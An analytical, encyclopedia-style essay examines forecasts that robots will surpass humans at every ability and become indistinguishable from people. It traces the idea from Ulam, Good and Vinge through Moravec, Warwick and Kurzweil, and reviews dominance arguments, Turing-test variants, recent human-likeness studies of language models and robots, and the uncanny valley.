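# The Claim That Robots Will Surpass Human Ability in Every Respect

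## The claim and where it comes from

Some roboticists and futurists expect robots to become so capable that nobody could tell them from people, and then to surpass people at everything. This forecast grew out of robotics and is a branch of a wider idea, the technological singularity. Most writers on the singularity have computers in mind, but this forecast is about machines with bodies, so it covers running, lifting and comforting a child as well as reasoning.

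A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them under its own control, such as a warehouse vehicle that finds its own way between the shelves. This definition excludes a chess program on a laptop, which cannot act on its surroundings, and a crane whose driver makes every decision. A humanoid is a robot in roughly human form. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve so far beyond humans that humans can no longer foresee or steer events.

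### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. The word entered writing about technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no argument for the remark, does not date it and does not mention thinking machines. Since he was paraphrasing, it is not certain which of the two men chose the word.

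The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual task, so the reasons for thinking that anyone can build one have to come from elsewhere.

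Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

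Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that people living before the change could not usefully predict what would follow. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that it might never happen, for instance if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most researchers supposed.

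Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, none of which requires a robot: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

### The version told in robotics

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years (*Mind Children*, 1988). In passages that organism.earth reproduces, he wrote that almost every essential human function, "physical or mental", would very soon have an artificial equivalent. Intelligent robots would think and act as humans do, however inhuman their details. They would build and improve their own successors, and biological humans would lose the evolutionary race to them.

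A second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), updated the forecast after a decade in which a computer had beaten the world chess champion and vans had driven themselves across thousands of miles of public road. Moravec wrote in his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, that robots would push people out of essential roles by performing "better than humanly possible". He was not greatly alarmed, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. He stated the whole claim most plainly in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Scientific American article that he revised for 2008. He was sure that properly educated robots "will outperform us in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical".

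Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, made a darker version of the claim in *March of the Machines* (1997). Warwick (1997) summarized his reasoning in *Come in humans, your time is up*, published the day after the book. He argued that humans hold first place on Earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. Machines keep getting more intelligent, and he warned that once they reach the human level, people should be ready for a life of slavery. He thought machines might never think or experience consciousness quite as humans do, and he expected them to win because of such differences. For example, a machine intelligence, unlike a brain, can spread itself over a network.

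The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest predictions about machines' inner life in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which reached a large public, though it is more about computers and scanned brains than robots. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he predicted that machines would claim to be human, to be conscious and to have emotions and even spiritual experiences, and that their behavior would make these claims convincing. He gave no simple answer on whether the experiences would be real, but expected people to settle the question politically after machines smarter than themselves had persuaded them. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotion and skill, including physical movement, within 25 years.

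*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) credits Moravec with the seminal work and Kurzweil with popularising it, and lists Warwick in a footnote among the side contributors. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has also argued that the story takes its structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed bodily world gives way to a perfected one. The likeness is clear in the last chapters of Moravec's 1999 book, where robots spread into space and a "Mind Fire" burns across the universe. This likeness may well explain part of the forecast's appeal, but it has little bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

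People who sell robots now talk in a similar way. In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar's quote of the day was a line from Brett Adcock, founder and chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure AI: "We're building a new species here". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*, described the vision behind it as humanoids replacing manual labour. The line mentions no ability and no date, so no result could count against it. Adcock has a commercial stake, as did Moravec, who by 2008 was chief scientist of Seegrid, a company founded on his research that sold self-driving tugs to warehouses and factories. Such a stake is a reason to give the speaker's confidence little weight, though it does not make the argument wrong.

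### What a body adds

Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to out-think everyone, but it would not need to do physical work. A claim about robots also covers everything people do with their hands, legs and faces, which includes much of the world's work. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, observed that computers could automate most of our informational needs and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people.

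A body also lets a machine act on the physical world. Warwick thought that an intelligent network without this ability would be limited to taking over the banks, the stock exchange and trade, but that weapons and other physical equipment would make the consequences more serious. In Christopher's interview *Kevin Warwick*, he attributed human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it".

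Third, a body makes the claim much harder to fulfil. *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 paper by Moravec, describes what happened in the early 1970s when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. By then, programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen. The best programs for controlling a robot took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec ranked their performance well below that of a six-month-old child. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but the robotics of the day could have produced only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

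Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Machines can often easily do tasks that people find hard, such as calculation, but are often bad at tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects. Moravec explained this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have needed to see and move well to survive, so evolution has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and Moravec argued that people are not very good at it, but thought they were because they had nothing to compare themselves with before computers.

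Moravec's paradox complicates the usual account, in which robots first match humans and then surpass them. Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by the time robots could see and move as well as a person, and he planned to combine the two. On that schedule, robots would never be equal to humans in every ability at once. They would be far ahead in some abilities while still catching up in others, and the last ones they gained would be abilities that toddlers have.

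### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the argument in quite this form, but put together, their reasons come to something like the following.

1. Human abilities come from a physical mechanism. Whatever a person does, whether catching a ball or writing a sonnet, results from the working of a brain and a body, with no further ingredient.
2. Machines can reproduce what that mechanism does, in the end so closely that nobody can tell the robot from a human.
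3. Nothing stops machines at that level.
4. No ability is exempt, including those that seem impossible to measure.

Moravec gave the fullest defence of the first two. His Scientific American article reduces them to the propositions that biological structure and behaviour arise entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. He thought the evidence favoured both, but granted that there was "room for brilliant people to disagree". Part of his evidence was that simple functions seem to combine into more complex ones. Programs could already read, recognise speech and guide a robot arm to fit tight components together by feel, and he took these abilities as early pieces of what a nervous system does.

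To his credit, he also said what would show him to be wrong. If computers reach the power he estimated is needed to match the whole brain, and some human or animal skill still cannot be put into a robot, then brains have something that computers lack. He saw no evidence yet of such a missing principle. That is fair, but by his own account the computers of 2008 roughly matched a guppy's brain, so the search had hardly begun and could not have turned up much evidence either way.

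The three men disagree about the second step. Moravec wanted robots that function as humans do and cared little how they did so. Kurzweil promised behaviour convincing enough to win people over. Warwick skipped the step, since his machines overtake humans by being unlike them. His argument is shorter, but it doesn't show that robots will have every human ability. If a robot can do everything a human can, any improvement puts it ahead. A machine that is merely different, and more intelligent, might beat people at nearly everything and still lack something they have. Warwick could accept that because his subject was who would be in charge, but it leaves a serious gap in the claim that robots will be better in every respect.

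These writers mostly support the third step with a short inference. Vinge wrote that if machines can equal humans, there is "little doubt" that people can build more intelligent ones soon afterwards. Warwick told The Independent much the same, arguing that machines have other advantages that would carry them past humans. Good gave a mechanism, which is that machines would design other machines. But his mechanism is about intellect, and it would take a further argument to show that a better designer leads to a robot that is also better with its hands or better as a companion.

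### Two kinds of ability

The fourth step is the most ambitious, and it depends on a distinction between abilities people know how to measure and those they do not.

A quantifiable ability is one with an agreed measure. Running speed is an easy example. If a robot and a person run the same distance on the same track, their times show which was faster, whatever anyone thinks of robots. Strength, accuracy and success rate at a set task are also quantifiable.

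A talent for consoling people is different. Some people plainly have it, and their friends know whom to ring after a funeral. Yet there is no unit of consolation. Two onlookers may disagree about which of two visitors did a widow more good, and the widow may prefer a clumsy visit from someone who has also lost a husband to a graceful one from someone who has not. Consoling is an ephemeral ability, a trait that people say resists measurement. Creativity, empathy, love, wisdom and soul usually appear on the same list. (In everyday English the word means short-lived. The sense here is closer to "hard to pin down".)

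The border between the two is not fixed. A researcher could ask a hundred bereaved people how they felt before and after a visit, and average the answers. That would measure something, but people could argue about whether it was consolation. Those who believe humans will always be superior in some way tend to look for that superiority among the ephemeral abilities.

Good had drawn a rough version of the line by 1965. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. By the end of the century, the roboticists were claiming imagination for robots too. Warwick told Salon (1999) that intelligent robots can do "creative and imaginative things" that nobody imagined they could do. By his own account, the demonstration he had been describing was fairly simple and showed that robots learn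 and adapt. That seems to fall short of imagination, though it is hard to say how far without an agreed measure.

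## What "better in every respect" requires

When Moravec wrote that robots would outperform people in any conceivable area, he could have meant that for every ability, some robot will be better at it than people are (the fleet claim), or that one robot will be better than people at every ability (the single-robot claim). The single-robot claim is much stronger. It implies the fleet claim, but the fleet claim could be true even if no single robot surpasses people at everything, just as every lock in a building can have a key even if there is no master key.

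A list of record-breaking machines therefore supports only the fleet claim. One robot might outrun every athlete, another lift more than any weightlifter, and a third sew faster than any tailor. A long enough list would show that no single ability is beyond robots, which would remove one reason for doubting the single-robot claim, but it would not show that anyone can put all those abilities into one machine.

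Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to build a single system with every ability. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a pool of specialised services, one of which develops new services. Together they could perform any task at a superhuman level, even if no single system could do everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialists will also do better work. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for the same capacity. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either, unless it contains specialist parts and sends each task to the right one.

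For software, that exception is a large one. A robot could store a thousand specialist programs and run whichever it needed. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) similarly argues that people cannot easily copy abilities from one another, but an AI could in theory combine them all. A general-purpose robot also only has to beat people, so it could fold laundry worse than a dedicated machine as long as it folded better than any human. Bodies are harder to combine than programs, because a robot that downloads a program for surgery may still need finer fingers to use it.

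### Better than whom?

The claim also has to specify the humans. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. Describing the tasks differently can by itself move a forecast by decades. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but full automation of labour does not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Both dates may be far too late, but a 69-year gap between two such similar events is odd.

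Outperforming the average person is a fairly low bar, but the average depends on which people are counted. In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield suspected that people who predict robots as smart as humans have well-educated adults in mind, not two-year-olds. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would test both on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each.

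A system at the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, but not the same half every time. If the faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all ten, so almost everyone would beat the system on at least one. Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. If the faculties were independent, though, nearly one person in ten would still beat it on at least one (0.99^10 is about 0.90). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share would be lower, but it could not be below one in a hundred.

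Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is more demanding, since the machine has to surpass any human "however clever". To surpass every individual at every ability, a robot has to surpass the best specialist at each. It would have to outrun the fastest sprinter and outplay the best violinist. This is hard to verify. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to reach the highest human score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The sample is also unlikely to include the best specialist at each ability.

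People working together with tools are the hardest to beat. *Human ≠ AGI* suggests that an AI with all human abilities would on average outperform any one person, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets its bar for superintelligence at large groups of experts, but that bar rises as people get better tools. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence and have it do the task. The same problem arises for robots, since any robot that people control is one of their tools. To keep the bar fixed, the report requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It leaves out progress in general robotics, so it sets no matching bar for physical work.

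### Dominance and averages

A robot dominates a person if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Dominance differs from a higher overall score because it involves no averaging across abilities. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Ability | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 100 | 30 |
| Lifting | 95 | 40 |
| Finding a route | 90 | 60 |
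| Tying shoelaces | 35 | 90 |
| **Average** | **80** | **55** |

The robot is 25 points ahead on average, but it does not dominate the person, who is better at tying shoelaces. Improving its arithmetic or lifting would not change that. It has to at least match the person's score of 90 at shoelaces, and a tie is enough because it leads on everything else.

The average also depends on how much each ability counts, and how much each should count is a question about values. If tying shoelaces counted ten times as much as each of the others, the person would win by 79 to 49. Benchmarks usually rank systems by the plain average, according to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), although averaging makes sense only if differences between scores are meaningful. For some criteria, people can say which system is better but not by how much. That is enough to establish dominance, which no choice of weights can overturn.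 But often neither system dominates the other, as with the robot and the person in the table.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom required much less in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats people in 17 domains out of 20. It would meet Bostrom's definition, but it would not dominate people if they were better in even one of the other three. The word "cognitive" also excludes physical abilities, and "of interest" lets people leave out abilities they do not care about. Bostrom's definition is stricter only in requiring a large margin, since a robot can dominate people without greatly exceeding them at anything. His earlier paper *How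 Long Before Superintelligence?* compared superintelligence with "the best human brains", but again only in "practically every field".

Good's definition allowed no exceptions, at least for intellectual activities. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers a machine that meets this definition almost surely possible, but says it might not be, because for every activity at which machines do better than people, there could be another at which people do better. A single activity at which people always do better would be enough to rule out such a machine.

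In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), the economist Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, never does worse than that human in any game, and never plays below the human average. He proves that no such AI can exist if the human can read the AI's program and the AI cannot predict the human.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The pot grows every turn, and whoever stops gets the larger share. A first player who reasons strictly, working backwards from the last turn, will stop immediately, but in experiments people usually continue for a while and earn more. An AI that stops immediately therefore fails the definition, because it earns less than people typically do. If the AI tends to continue, it also fails, because a human who has read its program can choose the best moment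 to stop and earn more than it does.

Ismail accepts that the AI might be superhuman if any of his conditions fails. His conclusion seems to depend mostly on those conditions, since a human who could read a rival's mind would have the same advantage over another human. A fair test of dominance would have to give both sides the same information.

### The odds of winning everywhere

Even if robots are very likely to surpass people at each ability, they may be unlikely to surpass people at every one. Suppose there are 100 abilities, and robots have a 99% chance of eventually surpassing people at each. If the abilities are independent, the chance that robots surpass people at all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 abilities, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of surpassing people at all 100, robots would need a chance of about 99.9% on each.

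This calculation is weak because it assumes that abilities are independent, when in fact they share causes. A better motor helps a robot to run, lift and climb, and a better learning method might help with everything. Suppose there is a 98% chance that researchers find a general method that lets robots surpass people at every ability, and that without it robots have a 50% chance at each one. Each ability still has a 99% chance (98% plus half of the remaining 2%). But the chance for all 100 together is now about 98%, because if robots surpass people at one ability, they almost always surpass them at all of them.

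Correlation could also lower the chance that robots surpass humans at all 100 abilities. For example, robots might be certain to fall short at exactly one ability, with each equally likely to be the exception. They would then have a 99% chance of surpassing humans at any given ability, but no chance of surpassing them at all 100.

So the probability of the full claim depends on how closely the abilities are related, which probably varies. Walking on grass and walking on gravel are too similar to treat as independent, while walking on gravel and consoling a widow may have little in common. Even if the abilities are closely related, the full claim cannot be more likely than its least likely part. A person who gives robots a 50% chance of ever being better at consolation cannot give the full claim more than 50%, however confident they are about the rest.

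### Ceilings, thresholds and conflicts

Some abilities have a ceiling that people already reach. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and a careful child can learn to play perfectly, so no robot will ever beat that child. A robot might play faster, but speed is a different ability from playing well. If "better in every respect" means strictly better at each ability, the claim is false however good robots become. Dominance permits ties, so this example does not refute it. A ceiling that people do not reach still leaves room for a robot to do better. Perfect play at draughts also ends in a draw, as Ismail mentions, but people make mistakes that a program can exploit.

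*It's not Intelligence*, an essay on the consciousness blog Conscious Entities, suggests that inventiveness has a practical ceiling too. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but he could not have got far with it without the metallurgy for strong boilers, and being more inventive would not have helped. On this view, humans may already have enough originality for something like maximum progress. The argument is plausible for inventions that have to wait for materials, but much less convincing for mathematics, which does not depend on them.

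The same essay treats agency as all or nothing, so nobody can be a million times more responsible for their actions than an ordinary adult. If this is right, a robot that became a responsible agent would equal people in this respect, which dominance allows. If robots never become responsible agents, people keep a trait that robots lack, and the claim of dominance is false.

Responsibility may come in degrees. Parents hold a ten-year-old partly responsible for a broken window, and some adults are better than others at keeping promises and admitting mistakes. There could be a threshold for being an agent at all, with differences of degree above it, in which case a robot could do better than people.

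Abilities can also conflict within one body. A very strong robot usually needs large motors and a stiff frame, which make it heavy and therefore dangerous when it falls on someone. If a robot topples and its centre of mass drops by one metre, it releases about 780 joules if it weighs 80 kilograms, compared with about 200 joules if it weighs 20 kilograms. Lighter materials and padding would reduce the conflict but probably not remove it.

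How much the conflict matters depends on whom the robot is compared with. To dominate one particular weightlifter, a robot has to lift as much as he does and do no more harm if it falls on somebody than he would. That seems achievable. To dominate everybody, it also has to be as harmless in a fall as a toddler. No human combines that strength and harmlessness, and perhaps no single machine can. Two robots could easily provide one each, which would satisfy the fleet claim. Genewein and colleagues note that one AI could in principle use many robotic bodies, even swarms. Whether that counts as one robot is a matter of definition, but it differs from one body that does everything.

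### Is intelligence a single scale?

The argument that machines will be better at everything because they will be more intelligent than people depends on intelligence being a single quantity, on which every human and machine can be ranked. Winfield denied this, writing that intelligence is "not one thing that humans or animals have more or less of", and distinguished logical, emotional and social intelligence, among others. Conscious Entities separates computation, inventiveness and agency, and points out that a machine could have one without the others. On this view, asking whether a robot is more intelligent than a person may be like asking whether a van is better than a motorbike.

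The usual reply is that mental abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. In his similar analysis of 19 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten tests. By this measure, a single scale describes the models' abilities better than it describes people's.

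Scores would rise together even without a single underlying ability, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything and developers train them on much of the same text. Among models released since September 2024, Krakauer found that the share on a four-test battery was 64%, down from a peak of 92%. Models that were good at long chains of reasoning seemed to be separating from models that were good at recall, although he had only four models from that period. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier analysis that found a single general factor and another that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

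None of these tests involves a body, either. Moravec's paradox suggests that a machine's skill at algebra would be a poor guide to its skill at folding towels.

Even a general factor that accounts for 90% of the variation would not establish that robots are better in every respect, because it leaves room for exceptions, and a single exception would make the claim false. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are very good on average but have "holes" where they often go wrong.

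Critics who deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale have not refuted the claim that robots will surpass people in every respect. The claim requires only that robots be better at each ability taken separately, and a robot could surpass people at a thousand unrelated abilities. The criticism only prevents us from inferring that robots will be better at everything because they will be more intelligent overall. Anyone who wants to show that robots will be better at comforting a child has to give reasons specific to comforting children, or show that this ability depends on others that robots will have.

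## Being indistinguishable from a human

The second step of the argument is that machines will reproduce what people do so closely that nobody can tell a robot from a human. Whether anybody can tell depends on the circumstances. A mannequin can pass for a person across a dark street, but not once somebody talks to it. The claim therefore has to specify who the judge is, through what channel and for how long the judge observes the robot, and which tests the judge may use. A robot is indistinguishable from humans under those conditions if judges do no better than chance at telling them apart.

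Changing any of these conditions can change the result. An impostor who fools strangers may not fool the sister of the man he is impersonating. *Who are you?* (2026) addresses this harder task of imitating a particular person. The judge can also be a program, as in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where two of OpenAI's language models served as interrogators alongside people. A program might detect a robot that no person can tell from a human.

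### From typed questions to the operating table

The best-known test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. By this standard, the machine has to do as well as a man pretending to be a woman, which may mean fooling fewer than half of all interrogators.

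Turing limited the interrogator to text to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. A player could brag about being strong, but the interrogator could not ask for a demonstration. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine "more human" by dressing it in artificial flesh. Limiting the test to text is reasonable if the subject is thinking, but it leaves out physical work, which is most of what a robot is for.

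Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* points out that this forecast was separate from the test itself, though many people treat it as the pass mark.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that a test conducted only in text was too narrow. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for human in bodily behaviour as well as in conversation. It has to recognise, handle and describe real objects, and deal with real people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from a human's. Harnad cared little about looks, since film audiences had already grown fond of metal robot heroes, so a robot with a metal face could pass his test if it behaved as people do. Most people who say that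 nobody will be able to tell robots from humans probably have a stricter test in mind, one that a robot with a metal face would fail.

*Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) arranges the tests in a hierarchy. Turing's test, which Harnad calls the pen-pal test, is at the bottom. The robotic test comes next and covers facial expressions, blushing and perhaps even pupil dilation. The test above it covers internal workings and allows the judge to cut the robot open. To pass, the robot must bleed and give off brain waves, and surgeons must be able to swap its parts with a person's, although the parts may be synthetic. In the highest test, the robot consists of the same biological molecules as a human, and no physical examination could reveal a difference.

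Harnad also set a much longer time limit. He considered it scientifically meaningless to fool 70% of people once, and wanted a machine that could keep passing the test for a lifetime. If a judge has a 5% chance of noticing something odd about a robot in any five minutes, the robot will pass a five-minute test 95% of the time. If its chances stay the same in every later period, it will get through an eight-hour day less than 1% of the time (0.95^96 is about 0.007).

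Robert French thought that even the text-only test was too hard. In *Peeking behind the screen*, he argued that only something that had lived a human life, in a body essentially like ours, could pass a rigorous version of it. He compared it to a test of strength that uses a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody would pass, so the test would be useless. Harnad also doubted that a machine could chat coherently for long about objects in the world if it had never encountered any of them.

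Language models have since weakened both arguments. They have no bodies and have learned mostly from text, yet they talk fluently about objects and pass for human in short conversations. Both men could fairly object, French because ordinary judges do not ask the probing questions he had in mind, and Harnad because passing for a few minutes does not show that a model could pass for a lifetime. But the models' success suggests that people's writing contains far more about bodily life than either French or Harnad expected.

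### Passing in conversation

For decades, programs did badly at Turing's game. The annual Loebner Prize contest reserved its grand prize for a program that could reliably convince a panel of expert judges that it was human. Nobody had won the grand prize when the contest ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Soon afterwards, more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model. They recognised a human partner 73% of the time and a model 60% of the time.

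In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk with one partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and only 67% for real humans. The study's title is a little too strong, because the gap between 54% and 67% means participants could tell GPT-4 from a human to some extent.

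The same researchers then ran a test much closer to Turing's, circulating the results in 2025 and later publishing them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it used this persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the persona, the figures were 36% and 38%.

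In a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 as the human over the real person 59% of the time, and LLaMa 56% of the time. LLaMa's score was the same as in the earlier five-minute conversations, so the extra time did not help judges identify it as a machine.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% easily meets Turing's standard, but if judges could not tell the model from a person, they would have chosen it only about half the time. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of cases, so the judges were perceiving a real difference and misreading it. They tended to choose whichever partner made small typing errors, did not know things and avoided sounding formal, and GPT-4.5 fitted this idea of a person better than the actual people did.

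Language models have not passed every Turing test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible and set no time limit. Only one participant misidentified the language model, and the paper concluded that claims of a pass were premature. The unlimited time may explain why the result differed from those of other experiments, though the choice of model and its instructions could matter just as much. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt alone.

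*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would detect a model by its errors in language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the preregistered criterion. But 33 clear verdicts are too few to show that the judges were only guessing, because the same result would be unsurprising if they could identify the machine 60% of the time. In general, such tests are easier for a machine to pass when the experiment is small.

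Rapaport (2026) finds in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether language models have passed Turing's test and whether passing would be a sign of thought. There is now strong evidence for the narrower claim that a model with the right instructions can pass for a human in a short typed chat with a stranger.

### Passing with a body

Researchers have tested only small parts of robots' bodily behaviour for human likeness. An early example is *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), in which people played a shape and colour matching game with iCub, a humanoid robot that responded by pressing buttons. Sometimes a person controlled the robot and sometimes a program did. The program varied the robot's reaction times within the human range but did not reproduce the human distribution of those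 times.

When the program was in control, participants identified it correctly 50% of the time. Agnieszka Wykowska told Inverse that the robot had therefore passed this nonverbal version of the test. However, participants recognised human control more often than chance. They answered "human" more often when a human was in control than when the program was, so some difference must still have been noticeable. The task was also very narrow. Everybody could see that iCub was a robot, and participants only had to judge whether a human or the program was timing its button presses.

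A later experiment added speech and movement. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people ask a two-armed robot called IVO for information and hand it a package. A language model ran the robot for half of them, and a hidden person ran it for the other half. Each participant gave four judgments, and 71 of the 136 (52%) were correct, which is no better than chance.

Participants could not distinguish the AI from the human operator, and neither passed for human very often. Participants correctly recognised the AI in 53 of its 68 interactions, but they also took the human operator for an AI in 50 of 68, so they answered "AI" about three times in four whoever was in control. The robot's synthetic voice and movement software were the same for both, so the experiment tested what the operators said, not how the robot moved.

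Other researchers have isolated movement and touch. *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) reviews experiments in which a participant shakes hands through a stylus or a mechanical rail. In one design, the force on the stylus combines a real person's movements with a program's, and researchers use participants' responses to grade how human-like the program is. *Towards Motion Turing Test* removes differences in appearance by turning 1,000 recordings of 11 humanoid models and 10 people into plain moving figures. The 30 raters who scored how human each figure looked could still distinguish the robots fairly easily. The robots were easiest to identify when boxing, and their walking looked more human.

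A humanoid robot called IRON became briefly famous for its walk after the Chinese carmaker XPeng unveiled it in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reports that it crossed the stage like a fashion model, and that many viewers insisted it was a woman in disguise. The company released a video of the robot's insides, and the next evening staff cut open its leg covering on stage to show the machinery. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some people online still decided the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

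This was an easy test because viewers only watched a figure walk, mostly on video, and could not talk to it, touch it or hand it anything. The doubters suspected a person in a robot costume, so IRON had not passed for an ordinary human. Still, easy tests matter in practice. *I-Robot* warns that ordinary clothes are often enough to make a commercial humanoid look like a person, so someone could use one to fake an alibi on surveillance footage. Its remedy is a program that looks for robots by the way they move, trained on recordings from 38 kinds of humanoid.

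The most lifelike robots can therefore pass for human briefly, at a distance, in the right clothes and while doing something simple. None of these experiments comes close to Harnad's test, in which a single robot would have to talk, move and handle objects like a person for as long as anyone watched.

### The uncanny valley

Robots that look almost human may also repel people. Around 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the liking suddenly turns into revulsion. The liking would return if the likeness became complete, so a graph of liking against likeness has a dip. In *The Uncanny Valley*, the authorised translation of his essay, Mori (2012) gives the example of a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and even fingerprints, which looks real at a glance but seems eerie once someone realises it is artificial.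 He drew separate curves for still and moving objects, since movement also affects how people react. The English name "uncanny valley" came later, and Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, traces it to a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

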